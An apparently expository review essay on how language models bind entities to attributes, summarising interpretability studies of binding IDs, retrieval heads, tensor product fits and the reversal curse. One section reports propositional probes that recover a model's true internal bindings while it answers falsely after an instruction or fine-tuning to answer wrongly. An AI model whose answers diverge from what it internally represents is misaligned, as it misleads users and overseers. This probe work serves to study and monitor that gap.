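In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such steps at the last token when they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The top reading there was first 21, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and then 49 near the end of the network.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, builds on the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix as if it came from the last layer. This works poorly in early layers, where the model encodes information differently. The Jacobian lens translates the vector first:

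J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t affects the final vector at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 texts. W_U is the output matrix, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, at that position or a later one. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lists from the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

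Unlike a supervised probe, the lens needs no labels, and its directions come from average effects on the output. To intervene, Gurnee and colleagues swap a vector's coordinates along two lens directions and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than ordinary steering towards a word, because the model gave the number of legs an ant has rather than the word "ant". Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction does not merely encode the answer 8.

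Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with probe directions built from average activations for each unspoken intermediate. Lens directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of a probe direction's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the lens coordinates fixed. Most of the information in the probe directions had little to do with the answer, as with the date probes of Fadnavis and colleagues.

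The lens returns a list of single tokens, which seriously limits its use for studying binding. Gurnee and colleagues note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. For the box text, the lens could list both "apple" and "pear" without showing which fruit is in Box B.

### What a peak in a layer curve means

A plot of decoding success by layer shows where a particular tool can read an intermediate result, so the location of the peak depends on the tool. Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity with Patchscopes in early layers where the logit lens did not show it. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model or the lens is responsible.

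A drop after the peak is also hard to interpret. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the winning option became harder to read from the last line break in later layers. They suggest that attention had already copied it to the answer region by then. But attention copies information without deleting the original, so later layers must also have overwritten it at the line break or changed it into a form the probe could not read. The same caution applies to curves for box contents and binding signals.

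A model may also use readable information for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed the language it named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still identified the foreign sentence. To find where a model uses information held at an earlier position, researchers can change that information at one layer after another. The last layer at which the change affects the answer shows how late the model still reads from that position, and this layer need not be near the one where a probe is most accurate.

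## How does a model attach an attribute to the right entity?

To answer a question about Box B, a model needs information at earlier positions that links the box to the right fruit. Most work on this link starts from the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. Later papers keep the idea that an entity and its attribute carry matching tags, but they revise what the tags contain and find that one tag per pair is not always enough.

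### Matching tags

On this account, the model gives the k-th pair of entity and attribute an ID that depends only on k, whatever the entity and attribute are. It stores the ID at the entity's token, together with the entity itself, and stores the same ID at the attribute's token. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches. Feng and Steinhardt propose that storing an ID simply means adding a vector:

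entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f vectors represent the content (which box, which fruit), and the b vectors represent the ID. The table gives made-up values for the box text, with the content in the first two numbers and the ID in the last two.

| Token | Content | ID vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
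| Box A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| pear | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Box B | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 1) |

To find the contents of Box B, the model compares the box's ID, (0, 1), with each fruit's ID by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This gives 0 for the apple and 1 for the pear, so the model answers "pear".

The second ID vector minus the first is Δ = (0, 0, −1, 1). Adding Δ to the apple's activation gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the pear's gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Both fruits keep their content, but Box B now matches the apple. If we then swap the boxes' IDs the same way, Box B becomes (0, 2, 1, 0) and matches the pear again.

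Feng and Steinhardt made these swaps in LLaMA 30B, using two-person texts like the one about Alice and Bob. To estimate Δ for the countries, they averaged the activations at each country over 500 samples, so that the content averaged out, and subtracted the first country's average from the second's. Without any swap, the model was right at least 99% of the time. Swapping the countries' IDs lowered accuracy to at most 3%, and swapping the people's IDs to at most 1%. Accuracy here depends only on which of the text's two attributes scores higher, so a model that the edit had merely confused would have scored about 50%. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

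The account also makes two more general predictions. The first, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability, is that the activations at an attribute's own token contain everything the model needs to know about that attribute. To test this, they replaced the activations at one country, at every layer, with those from a different text and left all other positions unchanged. If the new activations came from "Peru", the model should now place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results fitted this pattern. When they replaced the activations for both the person and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave roughly even probabilities when asked about the old one.

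The other prediction, position independence, is that the model should match IDs wherever the tokens are. These models account for position when the attention block compares two tokens, so a token's apparent position can be changed without altering its vector. Gradually swapping the apparent positions of the two people made almost no difference. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of who lived there.

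Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The IDs also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, the researchers removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced the model to guessing, with 33% accuracy. They then added differences estimated from another task. IDs from a task about fruits raised accuracy to 80%, and IDs from one about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's own IDs. IDs from biographies, where an attribute is several tokens long, raised it to only 47%. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

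None of this shows what an ID consists of. The position test moved vectors that the model had computed when Alice came first in the text, so those vectors could still record that she came first.

### A direction for the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that a language model records the order in which a text mentions entities. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, and collected its vectors at the box label in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which needs no labelled data and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the vectors lined up along the first of these directions in the order the text mentioned the boxes.

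To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues asked it about the first box and moved the vector at that box's label along the direction in equal steps. In one text, where the first box was Box Z, the answers changed as follows.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
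| Answer for Box Z | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model answered "map" twice and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order corresponds to a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. Across many texts, three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. The edits had the most effect between layers 7 and 15, and similar edits worked in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

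Token position also increases from box to box, so the direction might have encoded position rather than the order of the boxes. To test this, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I see that" in front of the texts, which shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes. Values along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

They also rewrote the texts to mention an apple and a Box E without putting one in the other. The object's and the box's values on the direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The direction therefore encodes order of mention even when there is nothing to bind, and the model seems to use that order to find the matching attribute when the text provides one.

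This changes the original idea of an abstract ID, because if the k-th entity always has the k-th attribute, an entity's place in the order can serve as its ID. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that blends of ID vectors could also serve as IDs, and that the model confused IDs that were close together. One would expect both results if the IDs lie on a scale. However, Dai and colleagues studied only vectors in the question, so their experiments do not show how the model records the order while it reads the list.

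### From the box label to the fruit

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues identified attention heads that do the retrieval in LLaMA 7B. Their texts also had seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and a question of the form "Box F contains the". They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only the signal from one component to another. They worked backwards from the answer and found 72 heads in four groups.

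The process starts at the first "F", where Structure Reader heads collect information from the surrounding clause. At the second "F", in the question, Position Detector heads pick this up and work out where in the list the object is. Position Transmitter heads copy the place to the query position. There, Value Fetcher heads use it to decide where to attend, and copy the object directly from the token "apple". (Later work on what story characters have observed describes retrieval by pointers too, under the name of lookbacks.)

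To check that these heads are enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and kept the feedforward blocks. The reduced model got 66% of questions right, the same as the full model. When they instead kept random sets with the same number of heads, the model got almost none right, below the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects.

Prakash and colleagues tested what each group of heads passes on by using pairs of texts for which different hypotheses predict different answers. For example, one text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, with a question about Box X. Another puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, with a question about Box C. Suppose we patch some heads' outputs from the second text into the first. If the heads carry the object, the answer should become "computer", but if they carry its place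 in the list, the answer should become "cross", which is third in the first text. About 70% of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carry the place, while all the Value Fetchers carry the object. No such test revealed what the Structure Readers pass on, so the researchers named them after the tokens they attend to.

One prominent Value Fetcher is in layer 21 of the model's 32. Before the Value Fetchers act, the query position may hold a pointer to the fruit but not the fruit itself. A probe trained to name the fruit at that point could do no better than guess among the fruits, though a probe for the fruit's place in the list could succeed. The first probe's failure would then be weak evidence that the model lacked the right binding.

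The same 72 heads account for 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these had extra training on arithmetic, which raised their accuracy on the box task to 82%. Copying the outputs of their Value Fetchers into the original model alone raised its accuracy to the same level, so the extra training apparently improved an existing mechanism.

I think Prakash and colleagues' conclusion that the model mainly tracks position is compatible with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt reported. Feng and Steinhardt moved finished vectors to other places in the text, and the move had no effect on the model's answers. The heads transmit an object's place in the list, which the model can store in the vectors themselves. In texts with a fixed sentence pattern, that place is hard to distinguish from the token's number in the text, but the filler experiment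 of Dai and colleagues favours list order.

### Reading out whole statements

If a vector contains both content and an ID, we should be able to read the two separately and combine them into complete statements. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text in the study gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, making six statements.

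They began with one word probe for each of four categories: names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for each word in its category, calculated by averaging activations. At every token, it returns the word whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if all the products are below a threshold. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the name probe should return "Greg" and "Laura", and the occupation probe should return "nurse" and "physicist".

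The next step is to pair them up. In the made-up example, a box and its fruit had identical ID vectors, but in a real model the two can differ as long as later layers can match them. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a matrix H that makes b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) large only when k = k′. They took texts with two pairs and moved all the ID vectors to the midpoint between the first and the second, so that the model could only guess. Then they considered adding a vector x to the first entity and y to its attribute, and subtracting the same vectors from the second pair. Let F(x, y) be the model's average probability of the right answer, which is 0.5 when x and y are zero. Changing only the entities or only the attributes should not help, because there is still nothing to match. F should rise only if x and y correspond, so they estimated H from the mixed second derivative:

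H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

In the made-up example, moving the IDs to their midpoint makes each one (½, ½). Adding (½, −½) to the IDs of Box A and the apple, and subtracting it from those of Box B and the pear, restores the original IDs.

The 50 strongest of H's 5,120 directions were enough to swap the bindings of any two people in three-person texts, although H came from two-person texts. Distributed alignment search also found a subspace that worked for the first two people, but it failed to swap the bindings of the second and third.

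To score how strongly tokens s and t are bound, the probe uses

d(s, t) = h_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ h_t

where the columns of U are the 50 directions on the entity side and S contains their strengths. It attaches each attribute to the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with Greg than with Laura, the result is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple templates and compared them with asking the model directly. The table gives the share of texts with all six statements right and, in brackets, the average overlap between the output and the truth. Overlap is the number of statements in both divided by the number in either.

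| Texts | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Short stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Templates, after an instruction to answer the opposite | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Stories in Spanish, after fine-tuning to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

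A probe that found all the right words but paired them at random would get three of the six statements right on average. Its output and the truth would then share three of nine distinct statements, an overlap of 0.33. The probes scored the same on the templates when Feng and colleagues used random directions for the pairing. The 0.68 in the last row is therefore well above what word probes alone could achieve, even though the probes rarely got all six statements right.

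So a model can represent the text correctly while giving false answers. But in these two tests, the researchers deliberately caused the false answers through an instruction or training. A model has to compute the true answer to follow an instruction to give the opposite, so it isn't surprising that it still represents the true answer internally. A model that answers "apple" for Box B without such an instruction or training may have bound the fruits to the wrong boxes.

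Feng and colleagues' third test comes closer to this. The text says, in effect, that the nurse is male and the CEO is female, and the question is about the CEO's gender. The model's answers and the probe's output were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias affects both the binding itself and how the model uses it.

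The method has limits. In a three-person text, the binding score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps between them worked. The subspace also partly captures token order, as Dai and colleagues' work would suggest. And the probes identify the relation "works as" only from the fact that "nurse" is an occupation, rather than decoding it directly.

### A second index for the relation

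That shortcut fails when a person has two attributes of the same kind, such as a birthplace and a current home. A single ID per entity also fails, because both cities would have the same ID. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that models use one index for the entity and another for the relation, which together identify a cell. In the following example, Austin is in cell (2, 1) and Berlin is in cell (2, 2).

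| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They tested this with multi-sentence texts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They fitted a regression to predict both indices from a few directions in the activation at each attribute's token. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, most clearly around layer 15. When plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

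For the causal tests, Dai and colleagues asked analogy questions, such as what is to Jose as Perm is to Sean, because a direct question about where Jose lives would repeat the text's wording and the model might answer by matching phrases. In one test, they moved an attribute's activation to many points on the grid and recorded the attribute's logit. The logit was highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

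Another test shifted activations in the question instead of the text. If the example in the question is Sean and Phoenix, the answer for Jose is Austin. Moving the activation at "Phoenix" one step along the relation axis should make the model favour Berlin. In all five kinds of text, such shifts lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the predicted one. Shifting the entity index at the queried name, or either index at the query position, had corresponding effects. The model therefore seems to take the relation from the example and the entity from the question, combine them at the query position, and retrieve the attribute in the matching cell.

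Disturbing activations along the grid's directions also lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. This control is fairly weak, because a few random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will probably miss whatever the model uses. The shifts are better evidence because we can predict which answer each shift should favor.

The relation index depends on more than the order of attributes within a sentence. Dai and colleagues took the order of the relations from the first entity, then shuffled the attributes of the later entities. A regression fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. Meaning also plays a part. Attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", were close together on the grid, though order probably contributed to this because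 those relations were always next to each other in the text.

It is less clear whether different kinds of text share one grid. Directions fitted to one subject, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly for another. The fit improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. However, they defined a separate shift for each cell, so the shift uses the indices that the regression is supposed to predict, which guarantees some of the improvement.

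On the gender test, their probe attached the gender to the right person in 95% of texts that fitted the stereotype and 94% of those that contradicted it. The gap found earlier may therefore have come from the older probe, which casts some doubt on the inference that bias distorts the binding itself. However, the newer probe is a different one, fitted directly to labelled indices, and its accuracy is averaged over all texts, not just those where the model answers wrongly.

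All these texts are artificial, and models may use other cues alongside the cells. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gur-Arieh and others that models combine position with two other mechanisms, a combination that matters most when a text describes many entities. Researchers also don't know how a model assigns the indices as it reads, for example when a person is first mentioned as an attribute of someone else and later becomes an entity with their own attributes.

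## What form do bound representations take, and when does training produce them?

Binding IDs work by addition, which is enough as long as every fruit and every box has its own vector. When a single vector has to hold all the pairs, addition loses the pairing, as it did with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Paul Smolensky's tensor product, from the late 1980s, keeps the pairing by multiplying the two vectors in each pair instead of adding them.

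### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In the box text, the fruits are the fillers and the boxes are the roles. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a matrix, f rᵀ, and the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Let apple = (1, 0), pear = (0, 1), Box A = (1, 0) and Box B = (0, 1). With the apple in Box A and the pear in Box B, the rows of T are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the fruits trade places, the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 0), so T records which fruit is where. To find the contents of Box B, we multiply T by the vector for Box B:

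T r_B = apple · (r_A · r_B) + pear · (r_B · r_B)

The first dot product is 0 and the second is 1, so the result is exactly the pear.

Now suppose the roles overlap, with Box B = (0.6, 0.8). The same multiplication gives (0.6, 1), which is the pear vector plus 0.6 times the apple vector, so the pear still scores higher. But if Box C also contains an apple, and its vector (−0.28, 0.96) also overlaps with Box B by 0.6, the result is (1.2, 1) and the apple scores higher. T still contains the right pairs, so this binding failure comes from interference alone.

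With only Boxes A and B, we can avoid the interference by multiplying T by a different vector, u_B = (0, 1.25). Its dot product with Box A is 0 and with Box B is 1, so the result is exactly the pear. Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two such roles, so a third box makes some interference unavoidable. Even when exact recovery is possible, heavy overlap makes u_B longer, which magnifies noise in T. If the two boxes overlapped by 0.99, u_B would have a length of about 7.

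### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Two papers from August 2026 report that trained networks arrive at roughly this form without anyone building it in. McCoy and colleagues tested for it with a procedure called DISCOVER. Because networks store vectors rather than matrices, they write T out as one long list, vec(T), and allow a linear map:

h ≈ W vec(T) + b

The researcher chooses the fillers and roles for each input. DISCOVER then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, the researcher replaces those vectors with the formula's output, runs the rest of the network, and counts how often the answer is right.

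McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its place counted from both ends of the list, the substituted vectors gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and type of network. Giving all letters the same role, which discards their order, worked badly for these tasks but well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

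They then applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. When they replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The formula also allows precise edits. For example, in a sentence about a spy who helped a clever poet, subtracting "clever" as the object's adjective and adding it as the subject's should make the model respond as if the spy were clever. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average.

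Most of these edits changed the vectors at many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the target token, they could still replace one word with another, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. Feng and Steinhardt could swap bindings by editing only the attributes' own tokens, but the two studies' tasks are too different to say why the results differ.

A good fit does not by itself show that the network multiplies fillers by roles, because the formula could also fit a network that has an unrelated vector for every complete pair, such as pear-in-Box-B. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this solution because it needs so many units. To test for it, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula, for example every list with C in third place, and then tested the formula on them. If the pairs were unrelated, the formula would place n letters from withheld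 pairs correctly only by chance, or 1/n! of the time. It did much better than that in every case except a transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

### Probes that need no training of their own

If the formula describes a network's vectors, it also determines what a linear probe should look like. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, build such probes in three steps. They subtract b from the vector and apply an approximate inverse of W, which recovers T. They multiply T by the vector u for the role they want, and compare the result with every filler vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single probe:

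W_probe = F (uᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺, b_probe = −W_probe b

F lists the filler vectors, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the approximate inverse. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations, a trained probe on EmbeddingGemma named the object correctly 99.9% of the time and the constructed probe 99.8%. The match was looser on ModernBERT, where the figures for the subject were 99.3% and 89.6%. (Both models turn a whole sentence into one vector.)

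The constructed probes depend on labels, because fitting the formula requires knowing each sentence's subject, verb and object. They are still informative because they all use the same set of filler vectors. The subject and object probes differ only in u, as we would expect if the network uses the same code for "chef" in both roles.

Linear probes missed information that one of Zhang and McCoy's small networks could use. The network was a GRU, an older type that reads a list one item at a time, and it reversed six-number lists perfectly. A trained probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, and a constructed probe 57%. Yet when Zhang and McCoy gave the GRU's decoder the formula's vector instead of the real one, it still reversed 99.96% of the lists.

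It is not clear why the inversion step works so well. For the GRU, W maps a matrix with 4,096 entries to a vector with 256, which normally can't be undone. Zhang and McCoy suspect that the matrices vary in far fewer ways than their size allows. This is plausible, since 20 possible numbers in 6 positions make only 120 pairs. But in another test, where the matrix and the vector were the same size, the inverse worked on the formula's output and failed on the network's real vectors. Zhang and McCoy have no principled explanation for this.

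The formula also fits language models incompletely. It leaves 26% to 36% of the variance unexplained at the full stop, where McCoy and colleagues read the sentence. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from that position in GPT-OSS. It got 71% right from the model's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from DISCOVER's approximations, even though it was trained only on the model's own vectors. They conclude that the model follows the tensor product form imprecisely, and that the approximation removes the noise.

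Neither paper explains how attention and feedforward blocks produce these products, or how later layers read them. Several other binding schemes are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't identify which scheme a network uses. It is also unclear why networks often fail on familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it has only appeared as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop the structure only for combinations that appeared in training.

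### Varied data makes shortcuts fail

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the role of training data by training small models from scratch. In their main task, a model sees a pattern of three tokens and has to complete a second pattern that follows the same rule. After "cup lamp lamp, tree frog" the answer is "frog" (the rule ABB), and after "cup lamp cup, tree frog" it is "tree" (ABA). The words here are illustrations, and the experiments used arbitrary tokens.

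To test whether a model represents the rule separately from the tokens, they averaged its vectors at the third token, once over many ABA prompts and once over many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the other rule's answer. Except in the comparison of different numbers of prompts, every model in the table could solve all or nearly all new prompts of the kind it trained on.

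| What varied in training | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The models trained on 200 prompts had memorised them. The models in the last row performed almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts, but if a token has only ever been an A, a model can rely on that association instead of the pattern. When Li and Webb reversed the associations, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. The flip rates in that row also come from reversed prompts, so the low figure partly reflects models that could no longer do the task.

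Low diversity can also delay the mechanism instead of preventing it. Li and Webb measured most flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. A much smaller two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96% by the time it solved the task, apparently because it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

A second task required binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", again with arbitrary tokens, the model should answer "tall". Using half of the entities, Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the query position separately for questions about the first entity and questions about the second. When they swapped these averages in questions about the other half, the model always gave the other entity's attribute, so the signal does not depend on which entity the question names. The averages did not include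 these entities, but the model may have seen them before. The rate of swapped answers fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five, and to 44% when every token was always an entity or always an attribute.

Architecture mattered little. A network without attention, which receives all the tokens at once, also reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, though it needed about twice as many training steps on the first. But these are small models on artificial tasks, and on the first task the transformers did not develop all the attention heads that earlier work found in large language models.

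The binding result is also limited because every prompt had the same layout, with the first entity always in the first position and its attribute in the second. A model could pass by working out which slot the queried entity occupied and fetching the attribute from the next one. The swapped signal may therefore represent "first slot" or "second slot". Varying the tokens makes associations with particular tokens useless, but it does not discourage a shortcut based on position.

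### Training on images to correct a text shortcut

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose by relying on a positional shortcut. The paper's texts list coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), assign an item to each shape, and ask which item goes with a colour. A 12-layer transformer trained on lists of up to eight objects handled those perfectly, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

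Buzeta and colleagues then continued training the same model with images of the shapes in place of the written list, and later mixed written lists back in. The training examples still contained at most eight objects. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%. Images take up many tokens, so the gain might have come only from practice with long inputs. To check, they put meaningless tokens between the pairs in the written lists. Accuracy rose to 57.5% for the text-only model and 83.6% for the image-trained model, so length explains only part of the gain.

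To find out what had changed, Buzeta and colleagues ran patching experiments on pairs of inputs for which retrieval by position and retrieval by content predict different answers. In the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained model relied mostly on content. Their explanation is that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so its position gives no information about the answer. This fits well with Li and Webb's results if what matters is whether the training data makes a particular shortcut fail. The image phase used far fewer colours and shapes than the original text training, so a more varied vocabulary can't explain the improvement.

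The evidence from large models is weaker. On a text-only task, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% and its vision-language counterpart scored 76.0%. Across three Qwen generations, the vision-language models relied somewhat more on content than their text-only counterparts did. But the released models may differ in more than their exposure to images, and in the oldest generation the two versions scored almost the same on the harder retrieval task, at 30.6% and 30.8%.

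### Is the reversal curse a binding problem?

In all these tasks the facts are in the prompt. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) applies the idea of binding to facts that a model learns in training and stores in its weights. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". People call this the reversal curse and describe it as failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because a valid reversal must swap the names and also replace the relation with its inverse, in this case "wife" with "husband".

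Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is inconsistency: the model represents Mary Stone in lower layers when it reads her name and in upper layers when it predicts it, and nothing ties the two representations together. The other is entanglement, which resembles the interference between overlapping roles. Suppose a layer computes the representations a and b of two people from hidden activations α and β. A training step of size η then changes a by

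Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the training loss. The second term is an error that leaks in from the other person, and it grows with the overlap α · β. People with similar names are likely to overlap more.

Wang and Sun's experiments support both ideas. When each person had a single vector of their own, standard transformers learned to reverse facts they had been trained on in only one direction, typically ranking the right answer at or near the top. When people had two-token names with shared first and last names, accuracy was 0.0%. A design that predicts the person's internal representation instead of the name restored much of the ability, but it did worse in deeper models and when more people shared names. Adding a memory layer that keeps differently named people apart helped this design a lot but did nothing for a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the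 more basic obstacle. Wang and Sun acknowledge that these fixes rely on knowing in advance where the representations are and that each name belongs to one person.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) instead attributes the failure to left-to-right training, since models that see facts in both orders answer almost equally well in both. The two explanations are compatible because order bias describes which training data leads to the failure, while inconsistency is what's wrong with the resulting model.

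Results in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggest that a model can answer reversed questions without the unified representation that Wang and Sun have in mind. The paper examines training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. These methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to between 17% and 100%, but accuracy fell to 0% if the model never had to predict the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe often couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store two separate entries. The distances are only modest evidence for this, because the researchers compared vectors from which the model was about to predict different names, and those would differ anyway.

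Their proposal is therefore a plausible account of why standard training fails, but it concerns a different kind of binding from the one in the box text. Wang and Sun distinguish "conceptual" binding, which unifies long-term knowledge about one entity, from "perceptual" binding, which combines features of the input. They classify Feng and Steinhardt's work as perceptual binding, which they think transformers do well. A model that can't name Mary Stone's husband has failed to connect two representations of the same person, whereas a model that says the apple is in Box B has linked the apple to the wrong box.

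## What goes wrong when a text describes many entities?

Most of the evidence for binding IDs and order of mention comes from texts with two to seven pairs. Positions in a longer list are harder to tell apart, so a model that relied on order alone should start to confuse neighbouring entries. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three entities. It found that the signal for order becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, but that models have two other ways of finding the answer. Accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, according to the slides for a talk on this work, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*.

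### One patch, three possible answers

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like these.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

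They patched the last token's vector from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. At that layer, the vector encodes how to find "pie" in the second text, and the model applies the same method to the first. Its new answer shows what kind of method the vector encodes.

Positional retrieval looks up a place in the list. Ann's pair comes second in the second text, so the model should answer "jam", from the second pair in the first text. Lexical retrieval looks up the entity named in the question. That entity is Ann, who loves ale in the first text, so the model should answer "ale". Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer to the answer's own token. Here the pointer leads to "pie", which belongs to Pete in the first text. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

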